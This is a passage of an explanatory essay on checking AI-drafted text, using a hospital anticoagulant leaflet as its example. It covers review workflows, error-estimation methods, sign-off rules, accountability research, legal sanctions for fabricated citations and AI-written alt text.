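Screening abstracts is a different task from checking doses, so differences in how people work may not explain the whole gap. But screeners record their decisions before comparing them, and other reviewers can easily do the same. The leaflet's second reader should get a copy of the draft without the first reader's marks or approval, and return her own list of errors.

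### A workflow for the leaflet

Readers who look for different things are also less likely to miss the same errors. Each step in the following workflow is meant to find or prevent a particular kind of error.

| Step | Main target |
|---|---|
| 1. Sort the content by stakes | Errors that could injure someone |
| 2. Collect sources before drafting | Fabrications and outdated facts |
| 3. Tie each claim to a passage | Unsupported claims |
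| 4. Run automated checks | Invented references and miscalculations |
| 5. Have a specialist judge the substance | Omissions, and sources that are wrong or don't apply |
| 6. Have someone else check each claim against its source | Unsupported claims and copying mistakes |
| 7. Recheck after every edit | Errors that the edit introduced |
| 8. Log errors found after release | Errors that keep getting through |

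Most of the evidence concerns one step at a time, so it can't tell a hospital how many errors the whole sequence would leave.

Sorting the claims by how much harm an error could cause comes first, because it decides how much checking each claim gets. Suppose ten of the 40 claims could injure a patient if they were wrong. After one reader, there is an 18% chance that at least one of the ten is still wrong, and a second independent reader lowers that to 8%. Reading those ten claims twice and the other 30 once takes 50 checks, compared with 80 for reading all 40 twice. The case for sorting rests on this arithmetic, not on a trial. A pharmacist should do the sorting, because an instruction like "with food" looks harmless, but food can affect how much of some drugs the body absorbs.

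Collecting the sources means choosing the current guideline and checking its date before anyone asks for a draft. Collecting them first reduces hallucinations but doesn't eliminate them, as the tests of legal research tools showed. A pharmacist who has the guideline from the start can also check the draft against it without working out where each claim came from.

In the third step, the hospital asks the model to cite the page and exact sentence behind each claim, then cuts or researches any claim without a citation. These citations save time but can create false trust. In *HoT* (2025), models highlighted the facts in a question that their answers relied on, and 63 students judged whether the answers were right. The highlights made checking faster but tended to make students believe an answer. Students who saw them judged 84% of the right answers correctly but only 55% of the wrong ones.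 A reviewer therefore has to read the cited sentence and decide whether it supports the claim.

### What to do with automated flags

Software can look up the leaflet's six references, redo its sums and compare its claims with source passages, though these checks have the gaps described earlier. The hospital then has to decide whether people should read only what the software flags.

*PremiseCheck* (2026) tested a similar use of flags on peer reviews of scientific papers, in which 4.8% of the comments contained a factual error. Among papers with at least one faulty comment, a person who read only the three most suspicious comments on each would have found an error in 40%. The figure was 29% when GPT-5.5 judged the comments as a whole. Flags are useful for deciding what to read first, but anyone who stopped after those three comments would have missed every error in the other 60%.

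*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated two ways of using AI to review cases in an American food-aid programme. Even when the AI found every error that the simulation treated as detectable, only 21 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors if staff reviewed just the flagged cases. When staff also gave the unflagged cases an ordinary review, 27 met it. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions, but the same would apply to a leaflet, because ordinary reading can find errors that the software missed.

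Under the combined method, flagged cases got no further review, so any error that the person handling the flag failed to fix would remain. A flagged claim in the leaflet should therefore go through the later checks like any other claim.

Flags should also make errors easy to correct. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help and were less likely to correct its wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. If a pharmacist can approve a dose with one click but has to fill in a form to change it, she has a small reason to approve it.

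### Whether to highlight doubtful passages

A hospital could also have the model mark the most uncertain words in its answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people who had degrees but no medical jobs. Each answered eight hard medical questions with the help of AI answers, half of which were wrong. They could open the links in the AI answers or search the web. One group saw only the answers, and the others also saw the model's uncertainty in one of three forms.

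| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| Doubtful words shaded red | 73.0% | 64.8% |
| A diagram with a score for each step of reasoning | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| One score for the whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |

Shading the doubtful words made people agree with the AI more often. None of the displays significantly changed how many questions people got right. The diagram also made people check less. People who saw it opened a link on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who saw the answer alone, and they searched the web less often.

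The shading came from token probabilities, which are only a rough guide to whether a claim is true. *SpanUQ* (2026) warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unmarked text. Its own method measures uncertainty partly by consistency, so it assigns low uncertainty to a false claim the model repeats every time.

A pharmacist with the guideline open might use such marks better than these participants did. Until someone tests that, it seems safer to highlight claims that have no supporting passage. The pharmacist can act on that highlight, and it doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

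### Judging before reading the draft

Before opening the draft, the specialist can write down the doses and warnings the leaflet must contain. This list exposes omissions and might also keep her from anchoring on the draft's figures.

In an experiment reported in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people estimated a quantity after seeing a suggested figure and some background information. On average, those who saw the figure first moved 51% of the way from it towards the true value, compared with 68% for those who read the background first. Reading the background first reduced the figure's influence but didn't remove it.

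*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in a randomised trial with 70 doctors. Some used a version of GPT-4 from the start of each case. The others first answered with ordinary resources, then saw the AI's analysis and revised their answers. Doctors who started with the AI scored 85%, and those who started alone scored 82%, up from 75% before they saw its analysis. The difference between 85% and 82% was not statistically significant.

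This trial doesn't settle the question for reviewers. The AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors did with its help, so being influenced by it usually helped them. Reviewers need to notice the cases where it doesn't help, and the trial didn't measure those separately. Judging first doesn't always work either, as the experts who scored teaching videos showed.

Doctors who began alone spent 57 seconds longer on each case, a difference that could have been due to chance. Excluding six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions raised the difference to 92 seconds and made it statistically significant. For a leaflet that thousands of patients will read, a few minutes are worth spending on a list of essential warnings.

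The trial's transcripts also suggested that the doctors' answers influenced the AI system, even though it had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the answers they pasted in. A hospital that wants a second opinion from software should keep the pharmacist's notes out of the request.

### Why two people should check

The specialist and the claim checker need different skills. The pharmacist can recognise that a dose is unsuitable for patients with kidney disease, even if the guideline passage supports the dose. The checker doesn't need that knowledge, but must open the source for every claim, including claims an expert would accept from memory. The firm that filed the asylum brief had no claim checker.

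There is some evidence that people with different jobs notice different errors. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff prepared a drug in a simulation with planted hazards. Nurses and healthcare assistants were more careful about expiry dates and choosing the right syringe, while physicians were more likely to spot a documented allergy. But whatever their profession, staff typically completed one of the seven items in the formal double-check. Assigning two reviewers isn't enough if neither has a list of what to check.

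The leaflet's checker can work from a sheet that lists the 40 claims beside their source passages, marking each pair as a match or a mismatch. The pharmacist checks the same claims against her own list and her knowledge of the patients. A third reader, who uses a screen reader, can judge things about the alt text that the other two cannot.

### Rechecking after every edit

An edit made after approval can change a correct dose. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how much damage AI editing does. They gave models real documents from 52 fields and asked for a substantial edit, such as splitting a set of accounts into separate files by expense type. They then asked for the reverse edit. A perfect editor would have restored the original, so any remaining difference was damage.

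After 20 edits, the three best models had lost or corrupted an average of about 25% of the content. After the first two edits, the figure was already between 3% and 6%. The researchers also gave four models tools for reading files and running code, which made the results slightly worse. Most of the damage came from a few severe errors, which a reviewer could easily miss when skimming the finished text.

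These documents were longer than most leaflets, and the edits were harder than a change of tone. The best models tested were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and newer ones may do better. Still, this problem is easy to guard against. Ordinary software can mark every difference between the approved leaflet and the edited one, and the checker can compare each changed claim with the source. If an AI system has rewritten the whole text, the software will mark nearly everything, and the leaflet will need another full check.

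### Keeping a record

The last step is to log the errors that patients, staff or outside readers report after publication. The hospital records each error's type, how it got into the draft and which check should have caught it. Three wrong phone numbers in a year would suggest that nobody is comparing contact details with the hospital's directory. The log can't measure the error rate, because few patients recognise an error and fewer report it.

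The hospital also needs a record that each check took place. *AI-accelerated End-to-End Framework for Rapid Professional Upskilling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Ogburn, 2026) describes a training course that AI helped to write, with automated checks followed by expert approval. The automated checks found no invalid references among 268, but only five of ten chapters met the target for teaching material in a sensible order. The plan included expert approval, but the team reports that its records do not yet fully show that the experts gave it. The course had gained outside accreditation, but that doesn't prove that every step took place.

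### Measuring a review with planted errors

To measure how many errors a review misses, a colleague can plant ten errors in copies of several leaflets, keep a list of them, and have the pharmacist review the copies as usual. Comparing the results with the list shows how many of the ten the pharmacist missed. Counting the errors caught in an ordinary review doesn't show this, because nobody knows how many there were.

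Suppose she finds six of the ten planted errors and three real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, her catch rate of 60% implies that there were 3/0.6 = 5 real errors, so two remain. This estimate is rough because it relies on only ten planted errors. Her true catch rate could plausibly be from 26% to 88%, so between almost none and about eight real errors could remain. If she found 60 of 100 planted errors, the range for her catch rate would narrow to between 50% and 70%.

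The planted errors also need to resemble real ones. Litvak's first set of planted errors was so easy that the AI reviewers quickly found nearly all of them. He then made the test harder, but nobody knows how closely the final mix matches the errors in real papers. A hospital can start from its own log and plant the kinds of error that have got past reviewers before.

A fairly good average can also hide a dangerous gap. Staff in the *Opioid Room of Horrors* typically found or avoided six of the eight hazards, but only 55% noticed that the drug was the wrong strength or form. A hospital should report the catch rate for dose errors separately from the rate for errors in opening hours.

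Planting errors has two practical drawbacks. It makes errors more common, which may make reviewers more alert than usual. It also creates leaflets with wrong doses, so the colleague must keep those copies out of the publishing system and destroy them afterwards.

### Estimating what two reviewers missed

The other method compares the errors found by two readers, so it needs no planted errors. Suppose two people separately check ten leaflets. The first finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second reader found half of the first reader's errors, so she probably found about half of all the errors, which puts the total at about 20. Together the readers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so about four remain.

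The estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 12 × 10 / 6. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) reports that a Danish biologist used this method in 1896 to count fish. Software engineers later adopted it to estimate how many faults remained in a program after an inspection.

Webster and Kemp show that the simple formula tends to give too low a figure when the numbers are small. Their version for two people who each search for everything is:

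expected number missed = (*A* − *B* + 1)(*C* − *B* + 1)/*B*

*A* and *C* are the two readers' counts, and *B* is the overlap. For the ten leaflets, the formula gives about six missed errors (7 × 5 / 6), with a standard deviation of about five. That range is too wide to show whether the review was good or bad. The method works better with larger numbers. In a literature search where two people found 177 and 265 relevant papers, 171 of them in common, it gives about four missed papers, with a standard deviation of 2.5.

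Shared blind spots are a more serious problem, because an estimate based on two readers of the same guideline doesn't include errors that come from the guideline. Suppose there were really 30 errors, and ten came from a misprint in the guideline that both readers trusted. If the readers caught 60% and 50% of the other 20, they would be likely to find 12 and 10 errors, with six in common. The simple formula would still give four missed errors, although the true number would be 14.

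False alarms, by contrast, make the estimate too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) compares them to the "ghost" animals that appear in wildlife counts when researchers misread a genetic sample. Researchers never find the same ghost twice, so it raises one count but not the overlap. If three of the first reader's 12 errors were false alarms, the estimated total would be 9 × 10 / 6 = 15, and the number missed would be two instead of four. Someone therefore has to confirm each reported error before calculating the estimate.

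A hospital can also recheck a sample of what its reviewers approved. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) did something similar after excluding 591 papers from its survey. A second reader rechecked 122 of them and found seven that belonged in the survey. After adjusting for how the sample was chosen, the paper estimated that 4.5% of the exclusions were wrong, with a range of 0.7% to 8.4%. Rechecking 200 approved claims from past leaflets would give the same kind of estimate of the errors that remain, as long as the new reader went back to the sources.

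### What review costs

Careful review takes some, and sometimes all, of the time that AI saves in drafting. Most of the evidence comes from doctors' and nurses' replies to patients. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) collected 146,000 conversations from the Dartmouth hospital system, with all replies written by clinicians. The researchers trained models on most of the conversations, then compared AI drafts with clinicians' replies on separate sets of 100 to 300 messages.

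The researchers estimate that the best models would reduce a clinician's edits by 25% to 26%. A draft from Gemini 2.5 Pro contained on average 43% of what the clinician wanted to write, but only 20% of the draft matched the clinician's reply, so the clinician would have to delete most of it. Using one clinician's reply as a draft for another reduced the edits by just 24%, so the models' drafts weren't necessarily wrong. Much of the editing came from differences in judgement and style, which a more accurate model wouldn't remove.

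Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* says that editing an AI draft may take doctors longer than writing the reply themselves. The researchers have not yet timed this. One of them, the family doctor Tim Burdick, guesses that a draft helps substantially only if the doctor changes less than 30% of it. If 75% has to change, he thinks writing from scratch may be quicker.

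*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health workers in New York from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4% of the drafts they saw. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* gives the study's median response time as 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without.

If staff use about one draft in five, spending more than about six seconds on each draft they reject would cancel out the 24-second saving on each one they use. The software also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that never got a reply. Staff chose when to use a draft, so they may have picked easier messages that would have been quicker to answer anyway.

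Other hospitals had similar results. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, 122 physicians spent longer reading messages and no less time replying. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians chose the draft for 58% of messages, but the extra time they spent reading offset the time they saved writing. These trials used older models. Better drafts should need fewer corrections, but people will still have to read them.

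A leaflet may be a better use of AI than a short message, because a leaflet takes longer to write. Suppose the pharmacist would need three hours to write one from the guideline. If she instead spends three minutes checking each of the 40 claims in an AI draft and half an hour on corrections, she needs two and a half hours. If the draft gives no sources for its claims and each check takes six minutes, she needs four and a half hours, which is longer than writing the leaflet herself. The two methods take the same time when each check takes 3 minutes 45 seconds. These times are invented, but a hospital can measure its own on a few leaflets.

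Both versions would still need a second reader. In literature screening, using two people takes about 2.5 times as much working time as using one. A hospital could reasonably accept the extra work for the doses and have only one reader check the parking charges.

Writing from scratch is likely to take less time than reviewing an AI draft when the text is short and the writer already knows what to say, or when most of the draft would have to change. It can also be faster when the sources are hard to find, because a specialist who writes from a source she has just read doesn't need to track it down afterwards. If a hospital finds that AI drafts save far more time than this calculation predicts, it should ask whether the pharmacist is still checking the drafts against the guideline.

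## What expert sign-off adds

After the pharmacist and the claim checker finish with the blood-thinner leaflet, a senior doctor signs it. The fourth premise of the argument for reviewed AI content is that a signature makes someone do the checking and answer for it. Whether the signature has this effect depends on what the doctor states by signing.

### What a signature can mean

His signature could stand for any of four statements.

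| Statement | What it would take for the leaflet |
|---|---|
| I read it | Reading all the text, the dosing chart and the chart's alt text |
| I checked it against the sources | Opening the guideline for each of the 40 claims and looking up the six references |
| I am competent to judge it | Knowing enough about blood thinners to notice a dose that is unsafe for someone with kidney disease |
| I answer for it | Accepting the consequences if the leaflet harms a patient |

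A reviewer can remove errors from the leaflet by reading it, checking it and applying relevant expertise. Accepting responsibility for the leaflet makes it safer only if doing so leads someone to take those steps.

Suppose the leaflet reaches a surgeon at the end of a long clinic, with the pharmacist's initials already on it. He trusts her, so he looks at the title and signs without reading the leaflet or opening the guideline. He hasn't prescribed this drug for years. The hospital now has somebody to hold responsible, but nobody can tell his signature from that of a blood specialist who spent an hour on the text. The lawyer who signed the asylum brief was at least qualified to judge it, but he hadn't read the cases it cited.

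A hospital can avoid this ambiguity by having each person sign for their own work. The pharmacist confirms that the advice is right for these patients, and the checker confirms that every claim matches its source passage. The doctor confirms that he has seen both records, approves the release and takes responsibility for it.

### What the rules require

Laws and professional standards differ in which of the four statements they require. The Florida Supreme Court amended its rule on signing court filings in *In re: Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026). Since 15 June 2026, anyone who signs a filing has also represented that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Signers already had to represent that they had read the document, believed there were good grounds for it and were not filing it to cause delay. If a representation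 is false, the court can reprimand the signer, strike the document, dismiss the case or order the signer to pay costs.

The statement about good grounds is limited to the signer's "knowledge, information, and belief", but the one about authorities has no such limit. On a literal reading, a lawyer who cites a nonexistent case makes a false representation even if they sincerely believe the case exists. Lawyers therefore have a strong reason to look up every case, though the rule doesn't explicitly require it. It is less clear whether "accurately cited" covers a real case that doesn't support the argument, an error that a lookup misses.

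Florida's rule replaced differing local orders. Florida's Eighteenth Judicial Circuit (2026) had a broader certificate, in which signers stated that all factual claims, authorities and citations had been independently reviewed and verified. Florida courts may no longer require such certificates. Rule 11, which governs signatures in federal civil cases, also refers to checking, because signers certify that they formed their beliefs after a reasonable inquiry. Neither rule requires expertise, since people without a lawyer sign their own filings.

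American health law starts from competence instead. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and its regulations cover patients who speak little English. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation if any of these conditions applies:

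- The text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The original contains complex, technical or non-literal language.

A Spanish version of the leaflet would clearly need such a review. The rule doesn't mention a signature, and places the duty on the health organisation, not on the translator. It requires a reviewer competent in translation, who can confirm that the Spanish matches the English. If the English leaflet says 10 mg instead of 5 mg, a faithful translation will repeat the error and may pass the review.

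The European Union's rule on labelling AI text comes closest to covering all four statements, but an organisation can skip the review and publish the text with a label instead. The European Commission describes editorial control, the alternative to human review, as real authority to approve, change or reject a text based on its substance, and an editorial policy alone doesn't count.

The Commission also wants the public to be able to find out easily who is legally responsible for the publication. The responsible party can be a company and the reviewer one of its employees, so a reader may learn who is liable without learning who checked the doses. The rule covers only published text, so it applies to a leaflet on a hospital's website but not to an AI-drafted message to a single patient.

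### When the reviewer is really the author

Translators disagree about sign-off, and their dispute also matters for other AI drafts. ISO 17100, an international standard for translation companies, requires a second person to revise each translation, according to the ATC, an association of translation companies. Companies must also keep evidence of their translators' qualifications. Under an amendment (ISO, 2017), a translator can qualify with, for example, a degree in translation, or a degree in another subject plus two years of full-time professional experience.

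The standard excludes post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine's translation. A separate standard, ISO 18587 (2017), covers that work and the skills it requires. The ATC reports a continuing debate about whether post-editing counts as the second person's revision or as a first translation that nobody has revised yet. If it counts as revision, the post-editor is the only person who has to compare the text with the original; otherwise, a second person must do so too.

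A hospital faces the same choice when software writes a leaflet and a pharmacist corrects it. The hospital can call her the reviewer and publish, but then only one person has considered the claims, and nobody has reviewed the sentences she wrote herself. If it treats her as the author and finds another reviewer, two people consider every claim, as they do when a specialist writes the leaflet.

Both standards are under revision. DIN (2026), the German standards body, opened a draft of ISO 18587 for public comment from September to November. The draft replaces "machine translation" in the standard's title with "non-human translation output". The ATC says an earlier draft added a section to help managers decide whether a text is suitable for post-editing.

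| Rule | What someone must do | Who may do it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's Rule 2.515 | Read the filing and vouch that its authorities exist and are accurately cited | Anyone who signs | The signer |
| Section 1557 regulations | Review important machine translations | A qualified translator | The health organisation |
| EU exemption from labelling | Examine the substance and check the facts | Someone with relevant knowledge, or an editor with power to reject the text | A person or organisation that the public can identify |
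| ISO 17100 | Revise the translation | A second person | The translation company |
| ISO 18587 | Fully correct the machine's translation | A post-editor with the required skills | The translation company |

These rules don't test whether the reviewer understood the text. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying such a test on authors for its 2027 edition by requiring a video with each submission in which an author explains the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says it did this because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

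A video should expose an author who can't follow the paper's argument, unless the author has rehearsed a script that AI wrote. It won't show whether anyone looked up the references. A hospital could similarly test the doctor before he signs, for example by asking why patients shouldn't double a dose after missing one. The surgeon who read only the title might struggle to answer.

### Whether accountability makes people check

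The simplest argument for sign-off is that people tend to leave a job undone if nobody in particular is responsible for it. In a workplace survey, *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents, or 18.9%, described AI as moving work to someone else. When a sender didn't review the AI's output, the recipient had to. One respondent hated receiving AI text with a note asking the reader to verify it, "as if they're subcontracting the work to ME". Unlike those recipients, most patients can't check the output themselves, and a signature makes it clear that checking is the hospital's job.

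Naming a person also makes it harder to blame the software. Rogelberg (2026) reports research in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* in which people were more likely to blame mistakes on AI systems, and did sloppier work, when the systems were presented as "employees".

Requiring expert sign-off can also bring in knowledge that the drafter lacks. The staff member who asked for the leaflet may not know that a dose is dangerous, but a blood specialist would. This works only if the hospital chooses the signer for knowledge of the subject rather than seniority.

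The most direct evidence on accountability comes from *When humans stop thinking*, a study by Le and Kunz that a journal accepted in March 2026. They found that people neglect to check AI output mainly because they don't expect to have to justify how they checked it. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* summarises this less specifically, as nobody paying attention to the errors.

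The researchers ran six experiments with 1,370 participants. In one, participants played marketing staff deciding whether to approve four AI-written posts for a clothing shop. One post falsely claimed that the shop was open around the clock, and another offered free shipping on all orders when the real minimum was $50. The researchers told some participants to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. They told the others that basic verification was enough and that the posts could go straight to the client.

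People who felt less accountable reported more complacency, which Le and Kunz define as intentionally neglecting to check. Each extra point on the complacency scale was associated with about 75% higher odds of approving the false opening hours. The pattern was similar among 160 retail workers who reviewed an AI summary of customer feedback, and their years of experience made no significant difference.

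In later experiments, the link between low accountability and complacency was strongest when the task was complicated and people had other urgent work, as in many hospital pharmacies. Complacent people were also less willing to check the AI's output, but only when they worked in a team. A third signature on the leaflet could therefore make things worse if each signer assumes that the other two have checked the doses. Giving each signer a separate job should reduce that risk.

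What people had to answer for also mattered. In an experiment on warranty claims, some participants expected their employer to judge them on following the procedure, and others on their results. More complacent participants were more inclined to accept false AI output when they expected to be judged on procedure, but complacency had no significant link to accepting it when they expected to be judged on results. This favours Florida's statement that the authorities exist over a certificate that somebody has verified them. For the leaflet, "every dose matches the guideline" would probably be a better statement to sign than "I have completed the review".

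These experiments are weaker evidence than they first appear. Le and Kunz assigned people to groups at random, but their main analysis seems to use how accountable people reported feeling, not their assigned group. Someone careless might report both low accountability and little checking, even if neither caused the other. Felt accountability also explained at most 15% of the differences in complacency in the first three experiments, which is not much for a "primary driver". In the experiment with the shop's posts, felt accountability had a significant effect on approving the false ones only through self-reported complacency.

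The study therefore gives some support to the idea that accountability makes people check more carefully. It doesn't show how many more errors people would catch if they had to sign, and none of the experiments asked people to sign anything.

### When the signer takes the blame

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveys 41 such policies and argues that people can't do the oversight the policies expect of them. He thinks the policies can also do harm by making flawed tools seem acceptable, because officials can point to the person in charge of catching the errors. When a tool causes harm, the agency and the company that sold it can blame that person.

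Green's argument depends on how badly people perform as overseers. He wrote about algorithms that help governments make decisions, such as scores that predict a person's behaviour. An official often can't look up whether such a prediction is right, whereas a pharmacist can look up a dose. Even so, the physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages missed two-thirds of the errors, and most of the physicians thought the drafts were safe to use. A hospital that relied on reviewers like these would have the false sense of security that Green describes.

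He proposes that institutions should carry the burden instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence. A hospital could do something similar on a small scale by testing its reviewers with planted errors before it publishes any AI drafts. If they caught only a third of the wrong doses, their sign-off wouldn't ensure that a real leaflet was safe.

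Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, explains how a person with little control over an automated system can be wrongly blamed for its failure. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the person absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct display of the water level that mattered. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Managers had ignored a recurring problem with the plant's filters and had told staff to test valves in a way that saved time and money, but early news reports concentrated on human error. Elish makes a similar argument about the pilots of Air France Flight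 447, who shared control of a highly automated aircraft that crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board.

The doctor could end up in the same position. Suppose managers choose the drafting software and send him 30 leaflets without the sources on a Friday afternoon, for release on Monday. If one contains a wrong dose, investigators will find his signature on it. He was formally free to refuse to sign, but he had no realistic chance of finding the error.

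Elish's idea doesn't excuse every signer. Most of the lawyers who filed invented cases could have looked them up in a legal database. It is fair to blame a signer only if they had the time, sources and expertise to find the error, and the authority to stop publication. The EU's definition of editorial control covers the authority, but an editor with the power to reject a text may still have no time to read it.

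This also limits how far a hospital should go in judging people by results. Holding the doctor responsible for wrong doses gives him a stronger motive to check them, but if he can't check, it only determines who will be blamed. Penalties can instead fall partly on the organisation that controls the working conditions. According to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*, an Illinois court ordered a lawyer to pay $10,000 over misrepresented law in a brief and his firm to pay $49,500. A firm that expects to pay most of the penalty has a reason to give its lawyers time to read the cases.

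### Whether penalties reduce false citations

Courts have punished false citations more heavily over time, so legal filings should be a good place to see whether penalties make signers more careful. In theory, a lawyer will check a brief if the expected penalty exceeds the cost of checking. Suppose checking takes three hours, worth $900. In early 2026 a federal appeals court imposed punitive sanctions of $15,000 on each lawyer responsible for a set of faulty briefs. At that penalty, checking pays if the chance of being penalised is above 900/15,000, or 6%. If the lawyer would also have to pay $30,000 of the other side's legal fees, the threshold drops to 2%.

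How strongly the threat of a fine motivates a lawyer to check a brief depends on how likely he thinks he is to be fined. That depends on how likely he thinks the brief is to contain a false citation and how likely he thinks the court is to notice. A lawyer who believes the software never invents cases will put his chance of a fine at zero, so even a very large fine won't persuade him to check. Publicity about invented cases might change his mind, but only if he thinks his own software could invent them too.

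The number of cases has risen along with the penalties. UIC Law Library counted 367 American federal cases with AI-related errors in 2025 and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026, over twice the previous year's pace. These figures don't settle whether penalties work, partly because such counts include only the errors that someone caught, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out. If judges start checking more citations, the count will rise even if lawyers become more careful.

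Growing use of AI can also hide a falling error rate. Suppose lawyers use AI for 10,000 filings one year, and 4% of them, or 400, contain an invented case. The next year they use it for 40,000 filings, and the rate falls to 2%. The number of faulty filings still doubles, to 800.

UNC Law Library reports that about 60% of the American cases involve people without a lawyer. Many of them will go to court only once and have probably never heard of the earlier penalties. They also can't be suspended or reported to a licensing authority. Any effect of professional penalties should therefore appear mainly among lawyers, and a total that combines the two groups could hide it.

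A falling count is just as hard to interpret. Charlotin's worldwide figures fell during 2026, and he mostly credits better models and tools. Fear of penalties may also have contributed, but the totals don't show how much of the drop came from each.

Florida might offer a better test, because several of its circuits adopted their own certificates in the months before the statewide rule and others didn't. Researchers could take random samples of lawyers' filings in both groups from before and after the circuits' orders, and look up every citation. If false citations fell faster in the circuits with certificates, that would be evidence of deterrence, since lawyers in both groups could use the same models. The comparison could still mislead, because a circuit may have adopted a certificate after a run of bad filings that would have ended anyway.

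Deterrence is probably weaker for a leaflet than for a brief, because no opposing lawyer or judge is looking for mistakes in it. The hospital can make discovery more likely by rechecking a random tenth of its approved leaflets against their sources. A doctor who signed 20 leaflets a year without making sure anyone had checked them would then have an 88% chance each year of having at least one rechecked.

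## Accessibility content, whose readers often cannot check it

The people who most need accessibility content are the least able to notice an error in it. A blind patient who relies on alt text for a leaflet's dosing chart can't check the text against the chart. A deaf viewer can't check a video's captions against the sound. Some people with learning disabilities use an easy-read version of a document, which has short sentences and pictures, because the original is too hard to follow.

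Elavsky and Bearfield (2025), in *Playing telephone with generative models*, call this problem "verification disability". They follow the social model of disability, which holds that people are disabled by barriers in their surroundings rather than by their bodies. Here the barrier is a description that comes with no way to check it. If readers also have no reasonable alternative to trusting the description, Elavsky and Bearfield call this "compelled reliance". Trusting a mostly correct system is often sensible, because readers would be worse off rejecting everything it produces, but those who trust it also accept its occasional errors.

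### Three descriptions of one chart

Suppose the leaflet's chart has two rows. Most patients take 5 mg in the morning and 5 mg in the evening, and patients with severe kidney disease take 2.5 mg each time. Here are three possible alt texts.

| Alt text | Result |
|---|---|
| "A chart showing how much medicine to take and when." | Accurate but useless |
| "Most patients: 5 mg in the morning, 5 mg in the evening. Patients with severe kidney disease: 2.5 mg in the morning, 5 mg in the evening." | Useful but wrong on one dose |
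| "Most patients: 5 mg in the morning, 5 mg in the evening. Patients with severe kidney disease: 2.5 mg in the morning, 2.5 mg in the evening." | Right |

The first contains no false claim, so a pharmacist looking only for errors might approve it. A blind patient would notice at once that it gives no doses. The second is much more dangerous, because a patient with kidney disease who followed it would take 7.5 mg a day instead of 5 mg and would have no reason to doubt it.

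Ordinary accessibility software would probably pass all three. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Alt-Text Evaluation in E-Commerce* (Leonardi, Manca and Paternò, 2026) reports that such tools can detect whether an image has alt text but have difficulty determining whether the text represents the image. A person usually has to make that judgment.

The right alt text also depends on where the image appears. *Bridging human insight and automation* (Droutsas, Spyridonis and colleagues, 2026) defines an image's context by its type, function and intended message, and by the topic and purpose of the page. The first description might be enough on a page about leaflet design, but not in a leaflet that patients use to find their dose.

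For this chart, publishing the doses as a real table would be better than using alt text. A screen reader can read the table cell by cell, so blind and sighted patients get the same numbers. If a sighted person notices a wrong dose, the hospital can correct it for both groups.

### Evidence on AI-written descriptions

AI can help people describe pictures they don't understand. Staff at university disability offices often have to write alt text for figures from unfamiliar subjects. Raees, Iwamoto and colleagues (2026), in *How University Disability Services Professionals Write Image Descriptions for HCI Figures*, asked 12 of these staff to describe figures from research on human-computer interaction. Each person described four figures unaided, then four from another article with ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Everyone finished within 20 minutes when using ChatGPT, whereas everyone had used the full 50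 minutes without it and two people hadn't finished.

Eleven subject experts then rated two descriptions of each of 12 figures, one written with AI and one without, and tried to identify the AI-assisted one. They rated the AI-assisted descriptions higher for accuracy, completeness, clarity and two other qualities, even though some contained errors. One description of a classroom plan placed every device at the centre of a group of tables, but some were at the ends. An expert took this for an AI mistake that a human author should have corrected.

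The staff did little to catch such mistakes. About 65% of their requests asked ChatGPT to write a description, fewer than 10% asked it to improve one, and none asked it to check its descriptions against the article. One participant said ChatGPT had described some images so well that "I did not feel like adding my own stuff."

This result is encouraging for an office whose staff don't know the subject, but it doesn't show that AI would outperform a pharmacist describing a chart she understands. The staff always worked without AI first, so they had more practice by the time they used it. The researchers also chose the most consistent descriptions for the experts to rate. For moderately complex figures, the unaided descriptions scored slightly higher for accuracy (4.43 versus 4.27), though the researchers attributed this difference to chance. They left testing with blind readers to future research,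 which is a serious gap because a rater who can see the figure may not notice what a description leaves out.

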